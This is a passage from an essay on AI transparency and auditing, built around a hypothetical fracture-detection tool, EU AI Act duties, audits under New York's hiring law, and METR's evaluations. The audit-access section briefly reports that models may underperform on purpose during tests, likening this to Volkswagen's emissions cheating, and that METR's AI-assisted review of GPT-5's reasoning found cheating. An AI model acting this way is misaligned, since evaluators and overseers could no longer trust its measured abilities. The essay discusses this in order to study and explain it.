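A system complies with IEEE 7001 if it reaches level 1 for at least one group. Winfield and colleagues warn that stating only that a system complies would be misleading, and that describing it properly requires the levels for all five groups. A clinic that sees "complies with IEEE 7001" in a brochure should ask for the system's level for each group.

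### What European law expects users to understand

IEEE 7001 is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act makes similar information compulsory for high-risk systems. It divides the work between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. For the fracture tool, these are the manufacturer and the clinic. The Act's explanatory text, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72*, aims for deployers to be able to evaluate a system and understand how it works and what its strengths and limitations are.

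Article 13 obliges the provider to supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers. The European Commission's *Article 13* page, which incorporates the amendments of July 2026, gives the minimum contents. They include:

- the provider's identity and contact details
- the system's intended purpose
- the accuracy to expect, how the provider measured it, and known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it
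- known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse
- when appropriate, performance for particular groups of people, and information about the training and test data
- the measures for human oversight, and the maintenance the system needs

This is close to the leaflet for the fracture tool. The article's general requirement that deployers be able to interpret the output is ambiguous, but its detailed list is closer to requiring a good manual than reasons for each output. The manual has to cover a system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output only "where applicable", so a provider whose tool gives no reasons can still comply. But the figures for children would also be compulsory only "when appropriate", and manufacturers and clinics may disagree about when that is.

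Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system, such as the nurse. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a way that lets overseers understand its relevant capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

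The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the clinic's own duties as a deployer. The clinic must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also suspend use if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions. Authority and support are as important here as knowledge, because a nurse who knows that the tool is unreliable on children can do little about it if a manager objects to every extra referral.

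None of these three articles requires anyone to check whether the nurse has understood. Article 4, on AI literacy, came closest, and it covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Its original wording, given on the European Commission's *Article 4* page, required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI systems for them. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 replaced this wording in July 2026. Providers and deployers must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

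The old duty already required only effort, since organisations had to act "to their best extent", but they had to aim for a sufficient level of AI literacy. A clinic whose nurses learned nothing from a one-hour course would have struggled to show that it had aimed for that level, whereas now it could argue that it had supported their development. The duty was changed because, according to the regulation, a strict obligation did not suit every kind of organisation and was a burden, especially for smaller companies. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board must issue recommendations.

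The regulation also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 13, 14 and 26 will apply to Annex III uses such as recruitment from December 2027, and to the fracture tool only from August 2028. Two other provisions could further reduce what the nurse receives. The Commission must specify by August 2027 when existing product law gives equivalent protection, and in those cases parts of the AI Act, possibly including Articles 13 and 14, may be limited. Also, if the manufacturer lawfully sells even one unit of a model before the rules apply, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. This exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for use by public authorities.

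Until 2028, the AI Act does little beyond the weaker Article 4 to ensure that the nurse understands the fracture tool. A clinic that wants more than that has to ask for it when buying the tool.

### What AI developers disclose

The best evidence on what companies disclose voluntarily concerns foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. Researchers from Stanford and other universities score their developers out of 100 on whether they disclose specific items, from the sources of their training data to their usage policies. The latest edition of their index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 companies.

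The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and those models' effects on the economy. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release their models' weights but averaged only 30, so releasing weights did not guarantee openness about anything else.

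The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, so the result looks like a steep decline. Part of the decline may come from a change in method, because the 2025 edition was the first to revise the indicators, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

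The findings on testing matter most to someone deciding whether to rely on a model. Companies usually publish many test results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. If a chatbot's training data included the X-rays later used to test it, along with the correct readings, a high score could reflect memory rather than an ability to read the X-ray of the nurse's next patient.

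A high score on the Index would not by itself give the nurse operational understanding. Thirty-four of the indicators cover the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and energy. These matter to researchers, regulators and the public, but knowing how much electricity the training used does not help anyone read an image of a wrist.

### Information that people do not understand or read

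Critics of transparency have long argued that disclosing information does not ensure that anyone understands it. The communication scholar Mike Ananny and the AI researcher Kate Crawford made the best-known case for this in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). They argue that the ideal of transparency equates seeing inside a system with understanding how it behaves and being able to govern it. An organisation can release so much material that the important parts are hard to find. Disclosure also leaves individuals to find, interpret and act on the information, and it achieves little if they have no power to change anything. A system may also have changed by the time someone understands it.

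These are strong objections to publishing code, data or long reports and leaving the rest to the reader. They are weaker against the operational view, which asks for a small amount of information chosen for a particular user. IEEE 7001 partly answers them by including in its definition a requirement that the form be meaningful to the recipient. Organisations can also test whether the information they give users produces adequate understanding, including of a system's limitations and uncertainties. This evaluation is one of the measures in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026). The clinic could show its nurses ten old cases, including a child and a painful hand, and ask what they would do after "no fracture detected". If half would send the child home without another check, the leaflet has failed, even if it is accurate.

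Ananny and Crawford's point about power is harder to answer with better information. The nurse can override the tool if the clinic allows it. The patient can use the leaflet only to ask questions, and needs something like a complaints procedure or a right to an explanation to get a decision changed.

A related objection is that people do not read disclosures. Almost everyone has accepted terms and conditions without reading them, and a nurse with a full waiting room will not study a manual between patients. One reply is to provide details only when the user asks for them. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) takes this approach, proposing that users should decide when and how a system gives explanations, so that unwanted ones do not confuse them or waste their time. At the clinic, the screen might show only the result, with the figures for similar patients one click away.

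Progressive disclosure works for users who suspect that something is wrong. A nurse who does not know that the tool is worse with children has no reason to click for more detail. The most important limits therefore have to appear without the user asking, as at level 5 of IEEE 7001. The tool could take the patient's age from the record and display "misses about three in ten fractures in children" beside the result. Such warnings have to be rare, because staff soon learn to ignore one that appears with every patient.

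The clinic can also do much of the reading for the nurse. If the lead doctor studies the manual once and makes it a rule that every child with a painful wrist has a second X-ray, the nurse needs to know only the rule and, ideally, the reason for it. Hospitals already handle most equipment and medicines this way, which is why the AI Act addresses its instructions to deployers. The nurse's protection then depends on how well the lead doctor has read those instructions.

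### Developers' choice of what to disclose

The developer, who wants to sell the product, usually decides what goes into the manual. The manufacturer of the fracture tool could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy on adults' wrists and still mislead the nurse about its accuracy on children by leaving out the rest of the table.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index supports this worry. Wan and colleagues conclude that scores mostly reflect how much each company prioritizes transparency, and suggest that the major developers want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to aim for a high one. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies that sell to businesses are considerably more transparent than the others, with about five times as many points for information on how they built their models. Perhaps this is because businesses ask for such information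 before they sign a contract, which ordinary consumers cannot do. If so, a clinic or a group of hospitals has more influence than a patient who uses a chatbot at home.

Rules about the content of disclosures also limit the developer's discretion. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) calls for companies to consider whom the information is for and which decisions it might inform. It also calls for disclosures that are more consistent and easier to compare. Both authors have an interest in the matter, since Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, which has published its own recommendations on disclosure, and Allison-Hope has it as a client. But the advice is sensible for the fracture tool. If every manufacturer had to complete the same table, with the same age groups, readers would easily notice an empty row for children.

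Entries in a required format can still be false, so independent examiners should check them. A developer also cannot disclose a failure it has not found. The duties in Article 13 cover known or foreseeable circumstances, and the effect of a new X-ray machine may be neither. Clinics can fill some of these gaps by recording the tool's errors and reporting them to the manufacturer, if the manufacturer passes the reports on to other customers.

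### Systems with no fixed purpose

Everything on the leaflet depends on its first item, the purpose. The fracture tool does one thing, so a hospital can test it on a thousand X-rays and list the results. A general-purpose chatbot can read an X-ray, calculate a dose, translate a leaflet and draft a referral letter. Its accuracy differs between these tasks and may depend on how the nurse words the question, and an update can change all of this. No manual could list every limit, and one that tried would be far too long to read. A general warning that the chatbot "can make mistakes" applies to every task, so it does not help the nurse judge which tasks the chatbot does less accurately.

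This is the most serious difficulty for the operational view, because general-purpose assistants are now the AI systems that most people use. One response is to describe what a system can and cannot do in a particular use, instead of in general. Winikoff and colleagues, for example, applied their scoresheet to ChatGPT for only one use, recommending activities to visitors to a city. ChatGPT answered different kinds of questions about its recommendations well, but they found no information about whether its explanations reflected its actual reasons. Similarly, a hospital could test a particular version of a chatbot on wrist X-rays and write a leaflet for that use alone.

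European law takes a similar approach when a company turns a general system into a high-risk one, for example by building a fracture tool on top of a chatbot. That company becomes the provider and must supply instructions. Under the 2026 amendment, the original developer must tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, unless the developer has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

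The remaining case is a nurse who opens a chatbot and uploads an X-ray, a use that nobody may have tested or written a leaflet for. The nurse can still learn some general habits, such as asking for something checkable, recording the answer and noting which version gave it. But of the six items, the nurse may have only the check. If the check can settle whether the wrist is broken, the nurse no longer needs to rely on the chatbot. Otherwise, the nurse has no error rate with which to judge the risk of relying on it.

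## The view that others can examine the system for the user: auditability

Defenders of auditability argue that users need not understand an AI system themselves if competent, independent people have examined it for them. The nurse who uploads an X-ray to an untested chatbot does not know its error rate and could not work it out between patients. Inspectors could measure it, and learn other things that no user could learn alone, if they had a few thousand X-rays, later scans to establish the right answers, and access to the developer's records.

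### Passengers, pilots and inspectors

Air travel is a natural comparison. Few passengers know how a jet engine works, and nobody calls them reckless for boarding. A regulator approves each type of aircraft before airlines may fly it, mechanics inspect each plane on a schedule, and investigators publish what they learn from crashes. Passengers rely on what these people understand. Everyone depends on lifts, tap water and banks in the same way, and requiring people to personally understand whatever they rely on would rule out most of ordinary life. It would not make anyone much safer either, because a passenger who inspected the plane before take-off would be unlikely to notice a crack the mechanics had missed.

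The argument works only if the examiners are competent, independent of the manufacturer, able to get the information they need, and able to keep an unsafe aircraft from flying. Some of these conditions were not met for the Boeing 737 MAX. The American regulator had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing's own employees. New flight-control software could push the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

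The crashes also show a flaw in the comparison. The pilots' manual had not explained the new software, so the crew of the first plane did not know what was causing the problem. Passengers can rely on examiners to check the aircraft, but pilots have to know its limits and what to do when an instrument is wrong. At the clinic, the patient is like the passenger and the nurse is more like the pilot, so the division of labour justifies the patient's reliance more easily than the nurse's.

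### The steps of an audit

Suppose a group of hospitals hires inspectors to audit the fracture tool. They first set the audit's scope by deciding which version of the tool to examine, for which bones and patients, and in what kind of clinic. They also decide whether to examine only the software or also how nurses use it. An audit of the software alone would not reveal that staff at a clinic had stopped looking at the X-rays.

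The inspectors then need a standard, and their verdict can depend on which one they choose. In the hospital test described earlier, the tool missed 31 of 220 fractures, or 14%. It would pass a standard that lets it miss up to 15% of all fractures, but fail one that applies the same limit to each age group, because it missed 9 of the children's 30 fractures, or 30%.

A real dispute of this kind followed ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a score that estimates offenders' risk of reoffending. Verma and colleagues cite the investigation as an example of an AI audit. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have been labeled higher-risk. COMPAS's developer replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both findings can be true, and when the groups reoffend at different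 rates, an imperfect score generally cannot meet both standards of fairness. Auditors can measure a system against either standard, but they cannot determine from the data which one a court should use.

Next the inspectors negotiate access, which largely determines what they can find. They should then test the tool on X-rays that the manufacturer has never had, from several hospitals and machines, and try to make it fail, for instance by moving the letter in the corner of the image. In their report they should distinguish between what they measured, what they inferred and what the manufacturer told them.

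Audit findings protect patients only if someone acts on them. The manufacturer might retrain the tool, restrict it to adults or withdraw it, but somebody needs the power to require this and a set date to check that it happened. Verma and colleagues warn that when an external audit comes after release, slow remedies can let harm spread. The inspectors also have to repeat their tests after important changes, including those outside the software, such as a new X-ray machine or a clinic that starts to see more children.

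Auditors of company accounts have established methods and training for most of these steps. AI auditors mostly lack them, according to Verma and colleagues, and developers often treat documentation as slow, optional work. The same chapter cites older research that describes an audit as "an active process of making things auditable". One risk is that an organisation that expects inspectors will produce the records they know how to check, which may have little to do with the main danger.

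### What each kind of access can reveal

Outside evaluators of AI have often had only black-box access, meaning they could do little more than send a system inputs and read its outputs. In a 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors should also have white-box access to a model's weights and internal activity, and "outside-the-box" access to the developer's documentation, code, data and internal test results.

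Querying a system reveals what it does, including errors that its developer does not know about or does not want to disclose, but only for the inputs that someone tries. If one X-ray in 10,000 triggers a certain fault, about nine in ten audits that use 1,000 X-rays will miss it. Outputs also seldom show why an error occurred, so the inspectors may not know what else to test.

A system may also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted. Researchers caught the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. A language model might likewise do worse on purpose when an input looks like a test of dangerous abilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had to consider this possibility before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025*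 (2025) describes using another AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming strategically, and it caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident in the results. However, a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced an answer, and the checklist is reliable only if the company answers honestly.

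Inspectors can learn things from documentation that no number of queries to the tool would reveal, such as where the training images came from, who labelled them and which faults the manufacturer already knew about. If the records show that the images came from adult patients, inspectors would know to test the tool on images of children. But records can be wrong or incomplete, and even accurate records of the past do not establish how the tool will perform at the next clinic.

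With access to the internals, inspectors can search for failures instead of waiting to come across them, for example by calculating which small changes to an X-ray would alter the score most. They can also retrain a copy of the model to find out whether an ability the developer suppressed is still there. But the weights don't show the tool's history or how clinics use it, and inspectors who find a strange internal pattern may be unable to interpret it. Developers also fear theft of the weights. Casper and colleagues proposed reducing that risk with secure workplaces, legal agreements and software that lets auditors run tests on the weights without copying them.

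### The same screen message for a novice and an expert

Inspectors with full access can still measure the wrong thing if they examine only the machine. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept the basic idea of computational reliabilism, that a reliable process can justify belief in an opaque system's output. They object that Durán and Formanek attribute this reliability to the computation alone. A computer's output becomes a belief only when someone sees it and interprets it using what they already know. This interpretation is part of the process that forms the belief, so the reliability of that process depends on the person.

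In one example, a robot's camera software labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may take this to mean that the object is a door beyond reasonable doubt, while someone who knows the software's limitations will be more cautious. The same message can therefore be part of an unreliable process for the novice and a reliable one for the expert.

The fracture tool's test results give an idea of the size of the effect. A nurse who believes the tool's results for all 1,000 patients will form 50 false beliefs. Another nurse, who knows where the tool does badly, believes it only about adults' wrists and has everyone else checked another way. This nurse accepts 700 results, of which 14 are false. The first nurse's way of forming beliefs from the tool is therefore 95% reliable and the second's is 98% reliable, although the software and the X-rays are the same.

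Schmidt and Blatt accept that machines can be more or less reliable in the ordinary sense. They call this "computer reliability" and say that the reliability of person and system together largely depends on it. Experience would not help a nurse whose tool made its errors at random. Auditors therefore cannot tell from testing the software alone whether a clinic's staff will form true beliefs with it. To find that out, they have to test the tool with people like those who will use it. Schmidt and Blatt hold that the required rate of true beliefs depends on the moral stakes.

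### Certifiers and the officer with a radiation map

Under computational reliabilism, a belief can be justified even if nobody knows that the process behind it is reliable. Schmidt and Blatt think this is no use to someone who has to act responsibly. Users cannot step outside their own situation to see whether a process is reliable, so they need reasons to believe that it is. Developers may have such reasons, but most users and people affected do not, and a non-expert cannot easily tell which experts to believe.

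Schmidt and Blatt therefore argue that most people can justify their reliance only through certifiers. These institutions must themselves be checked, and other experts constantly scrutinize them. Schmidt and Blatt think individuals are usually justified in accepting a certifier's word, at least in liberal democracies, where free speech allows critics to expose misconduct.

A certifier needs what Schmidt and Blatt call the construction model of the system, a list of the crucial design choices: the main elements, how these interact, the problems the developers foresee in particular uses, and what they have done about them so far. For the fracture tool, it would include the choice of adult training images, the expected trouble with growing bones, and any measure against it. Without this information, a certifier would have little idea where errors might come from or what kind to look for. Reliabilism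 therefore still requires some transparency, though the information can go to the certifier instead of the user, much as EU law requires technical documentation for the authorities. Schmidt and Blatt add that certifiers should sometimes run something like a clinical trial.

The KIARA research project illustrates this view. It is developing a rescue robot for hazards such as dirty bombs, which spread radioactive material. A police officer steers the robot through a suspected bomb laboratory while it maps the radiation. Hundreds of developers may have worked on the robot's components, and the officer cannot judge the quality of their work, so he or she depends on certification.

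But the officer can misread the map even when the robot works exactly as its makers intended. The map is designed to show radiation from solid objects, but in a contaminated laboratory the radiation may come from something else. Gamma rays may also overlap with alpha or beta rays, which the present map would not show. An officer who assumes that an area shown as clear is safe could send people into danger. The officer therefore has to understand these limits personally and have practised judging when to distrust the map. Schmidt and Blatt want certification to cover this training as well as the robot.

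The example shows fairly clearly how much certifiers can do for users. They can check whether the sensors and software do what the developers claim, and they can list the conditions in which the map misleads. But unless the robot can detect those conditions itself, someone at the scene has to recognise them. The argument's claim that people are usually justified in trusting certifiers is less secure, because it depends on how certifiers actually behave, and those who examine AI have had little time to build a track record.

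### Koskinen and Ortmann on whether anyone understands

The division of labour may also fail if no certifier can understand the system either. Koskinen (2023) raises this problem for research that uses deep networks in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*. Scientists work in teams whose members often lack the expertise to check one another's results. They depend on their colleagues' honesty and care, so they need trust rather than mere reliance.

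People can rely on an instrument they don't understand as long as somebody else understands it and takes responsibility for it. A biologist who cannot explain a microscope can trust the engineers who built it. Koskinen argues that deep networks don't meet this condition, because even their developers cannot follow how they reach their results, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for them. One of the paper's examples is a small printed patch of psychedelic colours that researchers designed to confuse image classifiers. The classifiers labelled any scene containing the patch as a toaster, and it is not entirely clear why. A network's results can also depend on value judgements, such as which kind of error to risk, that no person made or can defend.

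Scientists have to support a claim with a public justification that others can examine. It need not resemble the thoughts that led to the claim. A network's output may have no such justification, only an approximate account after the fact. On this reasoning, Koskinen does not ask too much of networks, even though people cannot observe the workings of their own minds either. Koskinen sees no difficulty when a network merely suggests a hypothesis and researchers test it by other means.

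Jakob Ortmann argues in *Of Opaque Oracles* (2025) that scientists can rely on an opaque system without trusting anyone to understand everything it has learned. His counterexample is AlphaFold2, DeepMind's network that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Scientists need compelling empirical evidence that the system is reliable in the given context, and trustworthy researchers who have tested it properly.

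For AlphaFold2, much of that evidence comes from a competition. *Protein modeling in the AlphaFold era* (2023) describes how research groups have met every two years since 1994 to predict protein structures they do not know and compare their predictions with experimental results. Predictions rarely came close to experimental quality until the fourteenth round, when AlphaFold2's did so for most of the proteins. The organisers could establish this without understanding the network, and they can be held accountable for how they ran the test.

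AlphaFold2 also illustrates why Ortmann's phrase "for a given context" matters. Agarwal and McShan, in *The power and pitfalls of AlphaFold2 for structure prediction*, write that the program may be weaker on proteins that are not compact and rigid. It gives each part of a structure a confidence score out of 100, but crystallographers have found side chains pointing the wrong way in parts that scored above 90. A biologist who treats such a score as a guarantee makes the same mistake as the operator who reads "door, 100%". Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, writes that researchers mostly use the predictions for further modelling without testing them, and that experiments come much later.

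Koskinen and Ortmann both require trustworthy people, but disagree about what these people must know. Ortmann is right that inspectors can establish how often the fracture tool fails on adults' wrists without knowing how it works, and a clinic may reasonably rely on their result for similar patients. But Koskinen's worry and Duede's worry about past records still apply to conditions that nobody has tested. Responsibility may be easier to assign than Koskinen allows. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that developers can be responsible for opaque systems, and that some uncertainty about conclusions is unavoidable even in science done entirely by humans. A manufacturer that sells a tool it does not fully understand has chosen to take that risk, and can be held responsible for that choice.

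### New York City's law on hiring tools

These arguments assume that audits happen and that auditors look for the right thing. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, has tested that assumption on a large scale. Employers may use certain automated tools in hiring and promotion only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

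The auditor compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool, unless other laws against discrimination prevent it. The law also does not require the auditor to check whether the tool picks good employees, and a tool that selected people at random would have ratios close to 1.

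In the 2024 paper *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues reported the law's early results. Their 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore cannot distinguish an employer with no such tool from one that has ignored the law.

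In *Auditing Work*, another 2024 study, Lara Groves, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of the audits. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and the companies that sell the tools, and the interviewees disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Official enforcement did not make up for this. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

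The law failed job applicants because its scope was narrow, it set no pass mark, access to data was poor and enforcement was weak. Hardly any of this has to do with the opacity of neural networks. The central calculation is simple division, and a more explainable hiring tool would have had the same problems.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026, METR's evaluators had the kind of access that New York's auditors lacked. From 12 August to 29 October they worked at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held some fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied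 free use of its models for the work.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. Most readers cannot check how METR reached this conclusion, because Anthropic redacted what the report describes as "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could accelerate other developers.

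METR could share its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent redaction because readers know roughly what is missing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, especially regrets the loss of the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether the acceleration can continue.

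The public evidence supports a less definite conclusion. Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about the hidden evidence. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent team might have read it differently.

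METR has contradicted Anthropic before, which gives some reason for that trust. METR (2026) found in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and criticised the sample size and wording of a staff survey. Access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August report that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two, but in the private version it gave a central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early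 warning threshold.

The arrangement still depends on the company's cooperation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents evaluators as a way for the company to be accountable for decisions based on information too sensitive to publish, and says they must hold no equity in it. But Anthropic decides whom to admit, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can still require certain redactions. A developer with more to hide could choose not to invite any evaluators.

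Whether to call such work an audit is also in doubt. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science is not yet advanced enough to justify talk of auditing and verification. Companies seldom make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra, who works at METR, worries that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Evaluators of loss-of-control risk have no equivalent of the later scan that can settle who was right in fracture detection, so outsiders have more need to see the evidence and argue about it.

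### What a user may infer from "audited"

Neither a bias audit under the New York law nor METR's assessment would help the nurse judge whether a chatbot can read an X-ray, because both study something else. A certificate that appears more relevant may not help either. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, sets no error rate for their products, so a manufacturer can be certified under it and still sell a tool that misses nearly a third of children's fractures.

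Even when an audit examines the right thing, its usefulness depends on how reliably it rejects unsafe tools. Suppose that 80 of 100 fracture tools on the market are safe, and that an audit passes 95% of the safe ones. If it also passes 30% of the unsafe ones, 76 safe and 6 unsafe tools will be certified, and a certified tool will have a 93% chance of being safe. If it passes only 5% of the unsafe ones, the chance rises to 99%. If it passes safe and unsafe tools equally often, the chance stays at 80%, and the nurse learns nothing from the certificate. To judge how informative a certificate is, a hospital could ask how many tools the certifier has rejected. A low number may mean that the audit is lax, but it may also mean that manufacturers fix faults before they apply.

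The kind of access inspectors have also limits what a user may conclude. Inspectors can support a claim about error rates with test X-rays and the correct answers. To support a claim that the tool will still work on a new kind of X-ray machine, they would need tests on that machine or a good understanding of what the tool responds to. To support a claim that patients fare better when nurses use the tool, inspectors have to study nurses using it.

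If the examiner is competent and independent, uses a suitable standard and has enough access, the nurse may infer that this version of the tool performs at the certified level for the patients and conditions the audit covered. That is a good reason to rely on it for an adult's wrist when the X-ray itself shows nothing decisive, but not for a ten-year-old's if the audit covered only adults. The nurse therefore has to know enough about the certificate to tell whether it applies to the patient.

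## Whether AI should meet a higher standard than medicines and human experts

A nurse may know that a tool is certified for use on adults' wrists but not why it found no fracture in a particular patient's wrist. Those who want reasons for each output consider this a serious fault, but their critics point out that people tolerate similar ignorance elsewhere. Doctors prescribed some painkillers for decades before anyone knew how they worked, and a radiologist may be unable to explain how they spotted a faint fracture.

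### London on medicines that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London made the comparison with medicines in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain, and it remains uncertain how lithium steadies mood. London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where experts know the relevant causes well enough to calculate what a bridge will carry and to explain the choices in its design. The argument runs roughly as follows:

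1. In much of medicine, knowledge of the underlying causes is poor, and plausible theories about them are often false.
2. Careful trials are therefore a better guide to what helps patients than explanations are.
3. A less accurate tool leaves more patients undiagnosed or sends more of them for needless tests.
4. So where knowledge of causes is poor, tested accuracy should count for more than the ability to explain.

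The history of medicine supports this view of theories. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that they were wrong. Researchers stopped another trial early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and retinol developed cancer and died more often than those who did not. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" when there is no firm reason to expect other benefits that outweigh the loss of accuracy.

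London also reinterprets the pneumonia model that linked asthma to a lower risk of death. The model was right about how patients fare with normal care, so the mistake would have been to use it to decide who would be safe without that care. London concludes that hospitals should validate a model for a specific decision and use it only for that decision. This is sound advice, but the researchers noticed the problem by reading the asthma rule. A trial might also have exposed it, but only by harming some asthmatic patients.

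London's argument sets a demanding standard for manufacturers, who would have to test a system on several sets of data, compare it with standard care in trials that measure patient outcomes, and recheck its accuracy as conditions change. The hospital's test of the fracture tool on 1,000 X-rays would be only a start. A full trial might randomly assign some clinics to use the tool and others to work without it, then count how many fractures each group found too late. Even then, the result might not hold for as long as a drug trial's, because a software update or a new X-ray machine can change the tool's accuracy, whereas every tablet contains the same compound.

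A tool's accuracy in tests also differs from the accuracy of the diagnoses patients receive. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, which gives designers a reason to build interpretable ones. Suppose that nurses alone find 70 of every 100 fractures. A black-box tool finds 90, but the nurses follow it only half the time, so together they find about 80. An interpretable tool finds only 86, but the nurses follow it nine times in ten, so together they find about 84. (This assumes that nurses are equally likely to follow the tool whether it is right or wrong.) The interpretable tool is then better for patients, but discovering this requires the kind of trial that London recommends.

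The right standard also depends on how independently a system acts. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes in medicine, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability. The fracture tool is somewhere in between, because the nurse makes the final decision but may have little to base it on except the tool's output.

### Whether human experts can explain their own decisions

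Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, compare AI with people instead of drugs. They support a legal right to an explanation, but object to demanding more from AI than from human decision-makers. One of their targets is a 2018 report by a committee of Britain's House of Lords. It found AI that could substantially affect someone's life unacceptable unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation", even if this delayed the use of neural networks. Their argument is this:

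1. People accept the decisions of judges, doctors and officials who give ordinary reasons, without asking what happened in their brains.
2. These reasons often misreport what led to the decision.
3. AI systems can provide reasons of the same kind that are no less accurate.
4. The standard should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides.
5. So nobody should demand a deeper explanation from AI than from people.

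People ordinarily explain behaviour by referring to beliefs and aims. For example, Mary stays at home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and distinguishes it from explanations based on a thing's design or physics. An equivalent explanation of an AI system's decision might be that a driver would have qualified for the cheapest insurance if they had done no more than a tenth of their driving at night.

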